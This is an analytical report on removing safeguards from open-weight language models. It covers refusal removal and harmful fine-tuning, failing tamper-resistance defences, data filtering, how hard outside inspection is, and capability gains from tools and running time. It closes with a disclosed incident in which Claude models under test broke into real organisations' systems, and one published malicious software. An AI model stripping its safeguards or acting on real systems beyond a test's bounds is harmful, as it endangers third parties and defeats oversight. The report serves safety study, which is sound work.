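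Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, argued that the plan could interfere with modernising the B-52 fleet and that the Defense Department did not want it, Albon reported. He and other opponents also worried about its effect on future negotiations, but they did not claim that the plan was difficult to carry out.

Russia would have timely warning only if reconverting the bombers took longer than Russia needed to detect the work and respond. The 2029 deadline follows the maintenance schedule, so the original conversions are a better guide to how fast the work could go. The Air Force converted 41 bombers in about 18 months without hurrying. At the same pace, 30 aircraft would take about 13 months. If Russia needed two months to detect and confirm the work, it would have about 11 months to respond before the last aircraft was ready. Working on several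 aircraft at once could cut that to a few months.

Building missiles and warheads also takes time. Scappatura and Tanter put the number of nuclear cruise missiles assigned to the B-52s at about 500. The 46 bombers that were always nuclear-capable could carry 920, so the United States already had more capacity than missiles. Another 30 aircraft would add capacity for 600 more but no weapons. They would let the Air Force spread its missiles over more bombers and bases, which has some value, but a large increase in striking power would require new missiles and warheads. The first production warhead for the next cruise missile is due in fiscal 2027. Producing the weapons is therefore probably the slowest step, and the ease of refitting an aircraft overstates how quickly the threat could grow.

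The launch tubes may offer less warning. The Navy began disabling them after September 2016 and had finished all 56 by September 2017, so the original work took less than a year. Reopening them could take longer, because each tube needs a gas generator and a missile, and submarines spend much of their time at sea. But satellites can photograph a B-52's status on the outside of its fuselage, while submarines with working and disabled tubes may look the same from above once the hatches are closed. Concrete in the tubes would have helped Russia even without inspectors in the country, because reopening them would have taken longer.

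## How cheaply the safeguards of open-weight models are removed

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse dangerous requests but mostly leaves in place the knowledge needed to answer them, so someone who removes the refusals does not have to teach the model the subject. Similarly, when the US Navy disabled its Trident launch tubes by removing a part and bolting the covers shut, each tube still had room for a missile.

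### Refusals and knowledge

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a collection that can run to trillions of words and word fragments, and it acquires most of its knowledge. Later training teaches it how to respond to users and when to refuse them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

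*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews evidence of this separation from studies of the insides of trained models. In one experiment, a model trained to avoid toxic text kept its ability to produce it but learned to bypass that ability. In another, safety training changed the weights only slightly, so that parts of the model responded little to unsafe requests. Tests on 13 chat models showed that refusal depended largely on one compact internal signal, and that suppressing that signal left most other behaviour intact.

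Since users of an open-weight model can leave out its external filters, trained refusals are the main safeguard an attacker has to remove. Removing refusals is different from adding knowledge the model lacks, and the cost of doing either is not a measure of the harm that will follow. If a model knows little virology, then without its refusals it will answer every virology question but often be wrong. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised a model's rate of compliance with unsafe requests from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

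### The cost of removing refusals

In 2023, researchers used one graphics card and less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to about one percent. Later experiments tested whether this was typical.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of these studies, modified 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families in nine ways. Six modifications trained the model on harmful material. Two trained it on harmless material, to see whether ordinary customisation weakens safeguards by accident, and one altered the model's internal signals while it ran. The team tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and modification, as a patient attacker might.

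The team scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with high scores for answers that complied and were specific and convincing. It also retested each model on MMLU-Pro, a general exam, and counted only the settings that lowered the model's original score by no more than a tenth. For example, a model that started at 45 percent had to score at least 40.5 percent afterward. Without this condition the results would have been misleading, because heavy retraining can badly damage a model's general abilities. One modified version of Qwen3-8B gave harmful-looking answers, but its exam score fell from 59 percent to 18 percent.

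Even with the condition, all 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Those with 7 to 8 billion weights and no added defences scored 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective modification averaged 0.84 across the models, but ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, so an attacker gained little from a more sophisticated method. Five of the models were versions of Llama with published defences against modification, and those defences mostly failed.

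Training on harmless data also weakened safeguards, though much less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless modifications and 0.85 after malicious ones. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes could therefore weaken the model's refusals without meaning to. An inspector who found weakened refusals would have evidence of a change, but not of the owner's intent.

University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 as among the most popular open-weight models, but none had more than about 8 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in October, is in the three-trillion class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), making it more than 300 times larger than any of the 21.

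Hossain and colleagues ran a preliminary test on two larger models, using 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, both slightly higher than the 8-billion-weight models in the same families. Other researchers have since suppressed refusals in Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. Size alone does not seem to protect refusals, but a very large model needs expensive hardware just to run, so most individuals could not do this work at home.

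TamperBench measures how easily refusals can be removed much better than it measures how dangerous the modified models are. Answers score higher when they are specific and convincing, but such answers can still be wrong. The team also did not try to teach the models new dangerous knowledge.

A model's release date is a poor guide to how well its safeguards resist tampering. Young compared an older and a newer release in five pairs, with models of roughly 4 to 32 billion weights, by editing the weights directly and then using an automatic judge to count refusals on 972 harmful prompts. With one family of methods, the newer release kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than its predecessor across the pairs. With a different method, the range ran from 26 points less to 34 points more. Young gave each method the same limited search, so an attacker with more time might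 have removed refusals that survived these edits.

### Modified models in circulation

Developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards and shared them online, according to Casper and colleagues. Most people who want a model without refusals can therefore download one instead of making it themselves.

In a 2026 pilot, counter-terrorism researchers asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Two of the models were publicly shared versions whose makers had removed the safety training. One complied with 89 percent of the requests and the other with all of them.

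The ordinary models used for comparison did not refuse reliably themselves. Across the whole sample, only 57 percent of answers were full refusals. Compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent when a prompt stated a research purpose instead of a harmful one. Removing refusals therefore probably makes the most difference to users who state a harmful purpose, since those willing to lie already get many answers.

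The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse its designers had listed, and each prompt got a single text answer with no follow-up. It also included only two modified models, which cannot represent the thousands that exist. The graders judged that about a third of all answers gave more help than an ordinary web search would, but they assessed only the text, and nobody tested what a person could do with it.

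Removing refusals can also change unrelated behaviour. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared publicly shared modified versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with the originals. Each of the four models received identical briefings and made 5,400 predictions about whether a share on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. The originals never refused this task, yet the modified Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the modified Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both modified models still answered in the required format.

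Both modified versions came from the same publisher, and a stock-picking exercise provides no direct evidence of how they would handle dangerous tasks. But the experiment shows that a regulator who tests a released model may not learn how its modified copies behave, even on harmless work.

The clearest evidence of actual harm comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These images are harmful in themselves, while text about a weapon does no damage until someone with the materials and skill acts on it. Equally easy modifications can therefore have very different consequences.

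### The cost of adding ability

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025. Developers of open models had usually estimated how dangerous a model was by measuring how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead measured how dangerous the larger model could become. Before its release, they trained a near-final version to be as dangerous as they could make it, and then tested the result.

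The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data, good training software and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. One kind of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and another aimed to make it better at biology or at breaking into computers.

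The first kind of training easily cut refusals of unsafe prompts almost to zero without lowering the model's scores on general tests. The seven-figure budget covers everything the imagined attacker might do, so it is not the price of removing refusals alone.

For biology, the team trained the model to browse the web and gave it specialist material, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The model improved most where refusals had been the obstacle. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one beat the expert baseline of about 20 percent. Laboratory troubleshooting improved less. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on a test of finding errors in published procedures, every model scored below the expert median of 42 percent.

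The team compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse requests. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight Chinese model, with browsing.

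The team also compared gpt-oss with two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss. The team did not give these models the same dangerous training, and they probably could have scored higher with it. This strengthens the argument that releasing gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already get.

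OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss knew by filtering out some hazardous material before pretraining and cutting several biology datasets by about half. Even so, the model did roughly as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut. Halving a dataset still leaves a model plenty to learn from, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer removed the material altogether.

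By contrast, removing refusals made no difference in the hacking tests, because the original model never refused them. The team also trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges, the improvement was within the margin of error, and the model scored three points below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

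Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early. Training on hacking puzzles did little to fix these. This expensive training did less to add ability than cheap training did to reduce refusals in biology.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" level in either field. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The results contributed to the decision to release. Outside experts who examined the methods made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the experts had marked most urgent.

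OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, but it also had better training methods than almost any attacker, and it published results that others could challenge. The study cannot rule out a better attack, because its training datasets were fairly small, its tools were simple, and the team did not use further pretraining to restore the biology material that had been filtered out. The team also warned against comparing each release only with the open models already available. A series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one release looking like a large step.

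### Kimi K3 before any modification

In July 2026, a year after the gpt-oss tests, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a much stronger model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI had begun offering it online on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. An attacker would therefore not have needed to remove the safeguards for this use.

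The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while leading American closed models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the best closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

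A second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

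The testers had switched off the external safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep those safeguards on. An attacker who cannot get past them might therefore do better with a weaker model that does not refuse harmful requests.

The assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there might still fail against a well-run company. The testers also used the version Moonshot hosted and did not fine-tune it, so the scores may understate what a determined person with the weights could achieve.

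CAISI had seen similar behaviour in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack step by step and did not state such a purpose. Its refusals seem to have depended mainly on how a request was worded. The first test alone would have made the model's safeguards look much stronger than they were.

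According to AsiaOne, Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This differs from training a model to refuse, because an attacker may have to teach the model missing skills rather than just remove its refusals. The protection depends on how thoroughly Moonshot removed the ability and how much it would cost to restore it through further training, neither of which can be determined from the announcement alone.

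### How far open models trail closed ones

Since attackers can remove refusals so cheaply, the risk from open models depends largely on how capable they are. UK AISI estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

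The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The upper figure comes from simulated network attacks, in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests. CAISI separately found a lag of about four months in hacking and six months in overall ability.

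These estimates describe only a few models at one point in time. Two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, and UK AISI does not claim that open models will match them equally fast. UK AISI's figures apply only to hacking. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

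Refusals can usually be removed too quickly for others to detect the change and respond in time, so most of the warning has to come earlier, between when a dangerous ability appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open one. If testers need two months to recognise the ability in the closed model, a lag of four to seven months leaves governments and companies two to five months to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software.

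## Attempts to build models that resist modification

If removing a model's safeguards took months, governments and companies would have more time to prepare. Researchers have tried to slow removal by training models against simulated tampering, keeping dangerous material out of the training data, and making tampered models give wrong or useless answers.

### Training against simulated tampering

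Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as training that suppresses its knowledge of dangerous biology. Developers then repeat a cycle hundreds of times:

1. They fine-tune a copy of the model as an attacker would, for 64 steps. A step is one small adjustment of the weights.
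2. They measure how well the safeguard survived in the copy.
3. They adjust the original model so that its safeguard would survive a similar attack better, while trying to preserve its general ability.

In simplified form, the adjustments try to minimise this sum:

a × (failure of the safeguard after the attack) + b × (loss of general ability)

The numbers a and b set the importance of each aim. For biology, the team used a = 4 and b = 1. The second term is necessary because a model filled with random numbers would resist tampering but be useless.

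The defense also depended on how the team defined failure for the attacker. When the team trained the model to maximize the attacker's errors, it learned to block only the first few steps of an attack. Training it instead to make the attacked copy as uncertain as possible worked against the whole simulated attack.

The team tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions about sensitive biology, on which guessing would score 25 percent. The undefended model scored 70.5 percent and the defended one 28.1 percent. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the defended model's score afterwards averaged 35.2 percent. With the best of four other defences, the score rose back to 61.3 percent.

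The protection lowered the biology version's score on a general exam from 67.3 to 54.7 percent. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that resistance varied when an attack differed from the kinds they had simulated.

Defences of this type did worse in later evaluations. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR and another defence and found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed or different training software, overturned the original conclusions. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, defeated such safeguards without retraining the model. Casper and colleagues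 report that developers often claim their defences resist training on thousands of examples or more, but that the best resistance confirmed by outside testing was several hundred steps.

### Why the protection erodes

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that these failures have a common cause. A developer has to finish the defence before releasing the model, while an attacker decides afterwards how long to train, so any defence built around a limited attack can face a longer one. TAR's simulated attacks, for example, lasted 64 steps, and nothing maintains the protection once further training has moved the weights beyond what the simulation covered. A developer could simulate longer attacks, but an attacker could still train for longer than the simulation did.

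The argument covers 15 defences, including TAR. Most try to stop harmful training from working, but three try to make that training ruin the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model. The survey does not include training-data filtering, which doesn't depend on simulating an attacker.

To test the argument, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences, but not TAR, to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model on the same 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, which control how much each step changes the weights. Each of the 72 runs lasted 3,375 steps.

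Every defended model was more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. Most defences also did little to delay the increase, since harmfulness usually rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended models.

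One defence, VAA, did withstand attack on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. But the defended Zephyr was less accurate for legitimate users, answering only 42.5 percent of general questions correctly before any attack, compared with 66.4 percent for the undefended version.

The experiment varied only how long the attacker trained, so a more inventive attacker would probably have done better. But it ran each combination only once, and even its longest attack was finite. The argument shows why such defences cannot guarantee permanent protection, but only experiments can measure how much delay they provide, which was usually small for the six tested.

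### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Suppressed knowledge is still in the model, so an attacker only has to recover it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning it at all. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They used all the data for some models and removed documents related to biological threats for others.

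The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms typical of sensitive biology and passed more than 90 percent of documents without further review. In the second, a small language model checked whether documents with at least two of the terms contained concerning content. Filtering took less than one percent as much computation as training.

The team often skipped the second stage to be safe. The team's strictest version dropped everything the word search caught, which was about 8 percent of the main dataset and 9 percent of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. A milder version applied the second stage to the smaller set and dropped about 5 percent of it.

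The team measured biological knowledge with a public test that stands in for dangerous information. It first removed questions that a model could guess, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, but did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The team found no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

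The filtered models then withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text, an attack that took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The models gained some biology knowledge, but O'Brien writes that it stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Safeguards added after training had failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the other safeguards.

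The filter failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this at first, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt containing the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage could simply read it. This is persuasive for a single fact, but less so for a project that requires combining many technical papers. Casper and colleagues say nobody seems to have tested how much worse a large model would do at such work without specialist knowledge.

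How well filtering works also depends on the subject. It seems to work for precise technical facts that appear in few documents, but not for general behaviour such as toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests. Hacking knowledge may be especially difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Even in biology, OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data had little visible effect, though Anthropic reported results similar to those of O'Brien and colleagues.

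A reader of O'Brien's online summary objected that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from general science. The experiment cannot settle this, because its models were weaker than other open models of their size. If the objection is right, filtering will become less effective as models improve.

When filtering training data works, it comes close to the Chemical Weapons Convention's standard for converted factories, since the filtered model gives an attacker little head start in the forbidden subject. But developers can't apply it to a model that has already been trained.

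### Making a tampered model unreliable

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about biology to the training data. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology test. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) had more success by training a model to give false answers only after someone removes its refusals.

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, first removed the refusals from a copy of a model and collected its answers to dangerous chemistry and biology requests. The copy then rewrote each answer with one critical detail wrong, keeping the original tone and format. Russinovich trained the original model to produce these false answers while software simulated the removal of its refusals. Separate training kept the model's normal behaviour, including its refusals, mostly unchanged. Further training taught the model to give flawed answers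 in place of any usable ones that the simulated attack still produced.

A harmless experiment showed that a model can learn to behave this way. Russinovich trained one model to produce a marker phrase only under the simulated attack. It used the phrase in 0.55 percent of answers before a real attack and 99.98 percent afterwards. With ordinary training, the rate fell from 78 percent before the attack to 0.14 percent afterwards.

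The main test covered eight models, the largest with 122 billion weights. Seven met the criteria that Russinovich had set in advance. After an attack, between 51 and 90 percent of those seven models' answers to dangerous requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. The eighth gave flawed answers 20 percent of the time.

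The flaws were hard to notice. An automatic grader that judged how helpful answers looked usually gave the defended and undefended models similar scores. An attacker would therefore need a way to check the answers, which could be slow and expensive in chemistry or biology.

An attacker could still recover correct information by comparing many answers to the same question. This method recovered a complete procedure for 2 of 24 requests on one model and 15 of 24 on another. Training on outside material also weakened the defence. On one model, it reduced the share of flawed answers from 83 to 30 percent, compared with 20 percent for a model that never had the defence. Training on false outside material did not correct the flaws.

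Another AI model judged most of the answers, which may have exaggerated the effect. A human expert confirmed about 86 percent of the fatal flaws the judge had identified in a sample, but also found flaws it had missed, including in answers from undefended models. Adjusting for the expert's verdicts cut the estimated benefit roughly in half.

The defence has other limits:

- It does nothing if a user gets past the refusals with a clever prompt and leaves the weights alone.
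- It fails if the developer has already published an undefended version of the same model, because attackers can use that one.
- It has not faced the attacks that Zloczower and colleagues designed. Its training also simulates a particular kind of attack, so the erosion argument probably applies to it.

False answers can also be dangerous. Russinovich found that 6.9 percent of the defended models' outputs might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3 percent of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. Someone who downloads a modified copy for innocent reasons could also get false answers stated with confidence. A developer would have to warn users about this. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models.

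### How an outsider could test resistance

Suppose a developer says that its model resists modification. An inspector can attack the model and see what happens, but the result depends on which attacks the inspector tries:

cost of the cheapest attack that worked in testing ≥ cost of the cheapest attack that exists

If the cheapest successful attack in a test cost $50,000 and an untested one would cost $500, the test overstates the model's resistance by a factor of 100. A single successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, but if every tested attack fails, a better one may still succeed. The Office of Technology Assessment had hoped for a conventional missile that inspectors could confirm was resistant to conversion. Inspectors could have examined the missile's fittings, but nobody knows how to read a model's weights well enough to rule out every modification.

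Agreeing on the test in advance creates another difficulty, because a developer who knows which attacks an inspector will use can train the model to resist exactly those. American and Soviet negotiators specified their missile inspections down to the measuring points, but a missile could not be trained to pass. Casper and colleagues warn that weak common tests could encourage developers to add superficial safeguards. Inspectors would probably have to keep some of their attacks secret and change them over time.

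Few developers do even basic testing of this kind. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) offers free software for measuring what models can do without their safeguards, so a lack of tools does not fully explain why testing is rare.

Better tests could still make a claim of resistance more informative. Qi and colleagues recommend limiting such claims to clearly defined attackers. A developer might say that a model withstands a specific amount of fine-tuning on specific data. Zloczower and colleagues propose tracking harmfulness and general ability throughout the attack and running the same attack on an undefended model for comparison. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* adds that a test limited to fine-tuning is incomplete, because users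 who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with far fewer resources than retraining requires.

Tests also have to suit the defence. TamperBench would probably score the convincing false answers in *Fool's Gold* as harmful and so count the defence as a failure. Measuring how well this defence works requires experts who can recognise wrong answers, and the inspectors would then be handling dangerous information.

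Filtering gives inspectors more evidence than the other approaches do, because inspectors could examine the training data as well as the finished model. They could run their own filter on a sample of the data and look for material that the developer missed. They would also need proof that the developer trained the model on that data and nothing else. The UK AI Security Institute ranks careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the model among the most important measures for open-weight models.

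Even a thorough audit can go out of date. If, a year after release, someone discovers an attack that needs little compute, it will work on every copy people already have.

### Whether a higher cost is enough

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering laborious. Many people who might misuse a model have little money, skill or patience. Even filters that users can switch off stop some of them, and a defence that takes several days of expert work to undo would stop more.

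But computing time is a weak obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material may be harder to get. Building the biology test and its datasets cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous information might require rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues are less sure that data would be much of an obstacle. No experiment has measured how much an attacker would have to spend.

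A larger problem is that only one person has to restore the missing knowledge to a filtered model. That person could then share the result, just as people share models without refusals, so filtering would protect against unskilled users only until a skilled one published a modified copy. *Fool's Gold* might work better here, because a person who shares a tampered copy may not know that its answers are wrong. Filtering would work best if the few people able to supply the missing material had reasons to keep it, and the model trained on it, to themselves.

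## Tools and running time that add capability to unchanged weights

A Soviet Backfire bomber could fly farther if a tanker refueled it in flight, with no change to the aircraft. Similarly, a language model can do more with the same weights if its user connects it to other software or lets it run longer. Anyone running the model could get these gains even if nobody could modify its weights.

### How the same weights do more

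A language model only produces text. To make it act, a user runs it inside an agent program, which works in a loop:

1. The program sends the model a task and a list of available tools.
2. The model writes a request, such as a search query or a short piece of code to run.
3. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads.
4. The model writes its next request, and the loop continues until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

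Search gives the model facts it never learned, much as prompts containing the answer did for the models trained on filtered biology data. Code execution lets the model test the code it writes, and network access lets it act on other computers. On long tasks, the agent program can replace older parts of the record with a summary, so the model can keep working after the full record becomes too long for it to read at once.

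More computation can help even without new tools. Testers usually measure it in tokens, counting what the model reads as well as what it writes. A user can spend the tokens on one long attempt, which leaves room to find and fix mistakes, or on several separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. If its true success rate is 10 percent and the attempts are independent, a user who made ten would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, and on a real network the failures might alert the defenders. The user also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easier for a break-in than for a medical diagnosis.

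An inspector who compared the weights before and after any of these changes would find two identical files.

### Gains measured in training computation

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such improvements on a common scale called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with computation C scores 40 percent on a test, and 60 percent with a new tool. If training a model to score 60 percent without the tool would take computation C′, the gain is C′ ÷ C. A gain of 5 means that the tool helped as much on that test as using five times as much training computation.

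Most of the improvements they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Several required light fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat a model trained with about 20 times more computation on some tests. Its fine-tuning took about 0.1 percent of the computation used for its original training. Other improvements left the weights alone:

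| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Above 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Above 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Running the model in an agent program | Above 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments. They could often calculate only a minimum, and they had little confidence in any single figure. A tool also tends to help with particular tasks, while more training improves a model more generally. The figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step, so asking a model to do so now adds less.

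Their point that far more people could afford to add tools to a finished model than to train one has held up better. They cited an estimate that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million, which few organisations could afford.

### What larger running budgets revealed

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how the measured hacking ability of recent models changes with the token budget. The institute estimated the length of the tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from roughly two hours to 14. Around 8 percent of the institute's short hacking tasks required budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed the simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

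The gains were much smaller in some subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the budgets testers typically use with much larger ones, and averaged the results across six models:

| Test | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
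| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The figures for the two software tests are low partly because testers already used large budgets for them. UK AISI found that a tenfold increase from only 1 million tokens improved software results by about 25 percent. HealthBench is a better example of a real limit, because every model stopped improving within the usual small budget. The FrontierMath average is uncertain because the team used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

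McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit more than one answer. The best result across all submissions was 1.11 times the first-answer result on FrontierMath and 1.71 times on Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, retrying added 25.2 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong for the model, and 9.3 points when it did not. Even the lower figure overstates the practical gain, because the team counted a question as solved if any submission was correct, while a real user would have to know which answer to trust. In hacking, a model often gets right-or-wrong feedback from the task itself, because an attempt to enter a system visibly works or fails.

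These experiments show the effect of running time more clearly than the effect of tools. McFadyen and colleagues gave models the same tools at every budget, so their results do not show how much the tools contributed. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, also could not determine exactly how much of the improvement came from the agent software and how much from the models. It found that newer models made better use of large budgets than older ones.

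Runs of up to 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. The institute gave the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5 percent with 2 million tokens to 30 percent with 50 million, an increase that could be enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment.

### A test that was connected to the internet

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests,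 knew about the connection.

The models had their usual safety training but ran without the external filters and monitoring that protect the public versions, because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do. The case that later worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

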